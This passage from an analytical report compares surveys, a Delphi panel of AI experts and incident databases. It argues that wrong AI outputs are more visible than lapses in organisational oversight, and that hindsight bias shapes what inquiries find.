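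Those scores are low. The average organisation scored 2.3 on a four-level scale, up from 2.0 a year earlier, and only about 30% reached level three in strategy, governance or the control of agents. Organisations that gave a specific function clear responsibility for AI averaged up to 2.6, and those that did not averaged 1.8. Part of that gap probably exists because governance is one of the five things the score measures. McKinsey's ten main findings do not show whether organisations with higher scores suffered less harm, which would be more useful to know.

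Only about 8% of the organisations reported an AI incident. According to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*, a different McKinsey survey found that 51% had experienced at least one negative consequence of AI, and 30% had experienced inaccuracy. The surveys had different samples, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording. A manager who corrects a wrong sales figure has dealt with a negative consequence but may not think of it as an incident. IBM used a much broader definition and found an average of 54 incidents per organisation for agents alone.

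In a survey of 900 business leaders by the insurance broker Gallagher, 34% worried about AI hallucinations, 33% about privacy and data breaches, 31% about legal liability and 29% about cyber-attacks and fraud (Quinn, *AI Anxieties Causing Business Leaders to Rethink Risks*). Gallagher surveyed another 1,250 leaders in November and December 2025, and 57% named errors, misinformation and hallucinations, 56% legal and reputational risks, and 55% privacy violations (Gallagher, 2026). All three figures rose by 22 to 25 points, which suggests that the question or the sample changed as well as the leaders' opinions.

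Gallagher's newer list has 11 risks, with "overreliance and reduced human judgment" fifth and "ethical risk and weak governance" seventh. Half of the leaders named the eighth risk, declining employee engagement, so between 50% and 55% must have named the seventh, putting it at most seven points behind errors. Leaders who chose the seventh may have been thinking of either ethics or governance. Some who chose errors may have worried mostly that nobody in the company would catch them.

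Risk executives surveyed by Gartner (2026) ranked "information integrity" as the top emerging risk in the first quarter of 2026. Gartner attributes this to the spread of AI-enabled decisions and to uncertainty about transparency requirements, so the risk could involve both hazards. UK financial firms put data protection first in the Bank of England's survey. These rankings depend heavily on which labels respondents can choose from and whose losses they have in mind.

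### Asking organisations what they cannot see

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 17.6% of surveyed organisations could not tell whether their employees were using unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025. The figure for unapproved agents was 21.1%. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the survey's sample at 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. AvePoint commissioned the research and sells software for governing data and AI, so it benefits from alarming answers.

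The increase could mean that organisations now know less about which tools their staff use, or that more of them have realised how little they knew before. Suppose two lenders each have ten loan officers using chatbots on personal accounts. One has looked for such use, found its network logs incomplete, and answers that it cannot tell. The other has never looked and answers that it has no unapproved tools. The survey would count only the first as lacking visibility, although its oversight is better.

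A survey can detect a loss of oversight only if respondents already know about it. Wrong outputs are easier to report because a manager who has seen one invented figure can report it without knowing anything else about the system.

### A panel of 272 experts

Experts can consider failures that no organisation has reported. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

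The experts considered the same 24 risks that the MIT tracker uses, but rated the severity only of those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Suppose an expert gave the five levels 5, 15, 30, 35 and 15 points. The expected severity would be:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.35 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.4

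In the scenario where governments and organisations took no additional measures, false information had the fifth-highest average severity score, at 3.44. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest, at 3.49. Governance failure and lack of capability or robustness were outside the top five, so neither can have scored above 3.44. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th.

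Governance failure ranks below false information by expected severity but above it by the chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts put that chance at between 14% and 17% for governance failure and 12.8% for false information. But the 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, and different groups of experts rated the two risks, so the difference is too small to show which is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

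Overreliance's ranking also changed with the question. When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their field, overreliance came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their expertise more salient, or that the severity scale leaves out something the experts care about. The category is broad, covering emotional dependence on a chatbot as well as misplaced trust in AI during a medical emergency.

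### Why the panel says little about a single loan

The experts judged harm to society, on a severity scale that treats a financial loss as catastrophic above $100 billion and a death toll as catastrophic above one million. A loss below $10,000 is negligible. On this scale, a wrongful refusal that costs an applicant €500 would be at level 1. The hypothetical lender's 1,000 ordinary errors in a year would be at level 2, and its year with an undetected fault, which cost applicants €10 million, would be at level 3. Robodebt's A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts would be at level 4.

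One expert explained a rating for discrimination by estimating that biased decisions in recruitment, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year in total. Estimating total cost is a reasonable way to think about national policy, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to spend money on a better sepsis model or on someone to monitor the one it has.

The panel also used the MIT tracker's definition of "governance failure", which centres on regulation and oversight that fall behind AI development. An expert who gave it a high rating may therefore have been thinking of weak laws rather than a bank with an incomplete inventory. The panel identified finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors and rated health care highly vulnerable to overreliance, but it did not compare wrong output with lost oversight within either sector.

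The probabilities also warrant caution. Specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) advises against combining the probabilities into one total, because the categories overlap.

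### Why lost oversight is undercounted

Someone who finds a wrong output, such as a fake court case or a dangerous drug dose, can usually point to it. But lost oversight is often an omission, such as a test nobody ran or an email nobody read, so finding it normally requires access to the organisation's records.

People could learn from the news that a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but it took an investigation to establish in detail how Uber had managed its operators and safety risks. Richards and colleagues cite a study by Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk in this crash, including organisational and cultural ones. They note that such a detailed analysis was possible because official investigators had published their findings, which rarely happens for other incidents in the database.

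Public records could greatly undercount lost oversight. Suppose 100 harmful incidents all involve a wrong output, and in 50 of them the organisation also missed a clear warning. News reports describe the wrong output in all 100. Investigators examine four of the incidents and find a missed warning in two. The public record then contains 100 wrong outputs but only two of the 50 cases of lost oversight. If a classifier has to choose one category per incident, it may record even those two as wrong outputs.

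Charlotin's court database has a similar bias, because a judge can see a false citation but usually can't see whether the law firm enforces its AI policy. Company monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company with only automated monitoring might have missed many of these or found them later.

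### Why inquiries tend to find bad management

Investigators are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was before. The 97 emails that Knight Capital's systems sent before the market opened now look like a warning that any competent firm would have acted on. To judge how serious the failure to act was, an investigator would also need to know how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong.

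Investigators can also find some management failure in almost any organisation if they look hard enough. In IBM's survey, 77% of organisations said that their adoption of AI was outpacing their governance. Suppose ten organisations had serious AI accidents that had nothing to do with governance, and were otherwise typical of those surveyed. Investigators would still find weak governance at about eight of them, and each report could plausibly present it as a cause.

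The finding means more with a comparison. If nine of the ten organisations with accidents had weak governance, against 77% of those without, the odds of weak governance would be about 2.7 times as high in the first group. Even that would be poor evidence, since the difference between eight and nine out of ten could easily be chance. Inquiries rarely make such a comparison because they examine the organisation that had the accident, not similar ones that didn't.

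Some of these findings do not depend on hindsight. The department that ran Robodebt had test results showing the central fault in 2014, before the scheme began. Uber's use of a single operator also looks questionable, because other companies were using two. A warning dated before an accident or a comparison with similar organisations is much stronger evidence than a list of shortcomings compiled afterwards.

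Incident databases probably contain too little evidence of lost oversight, and inquiries probably contain too much. These biases do not cancel out, and nobody knows the size of either well enough to correct for it.

Near-miss reports could help measure the effect of oversight. Suppose well-monitored lenders stop 90 of every 100 faulty updates within a week, and otherwise similar lenders with poor monitoring stop 60. The difference of 30 would be a direct estimate of the effect of monitoring, which news reports and inquiries cannot provide. Sidhu and colleagues found that other high-risk industries collect near-misses systematically but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also recommend that organisations record their safeguards, approvals and escalation routes, which would let investigators check what people knew before an accident instead of reconstructing it afterwards.
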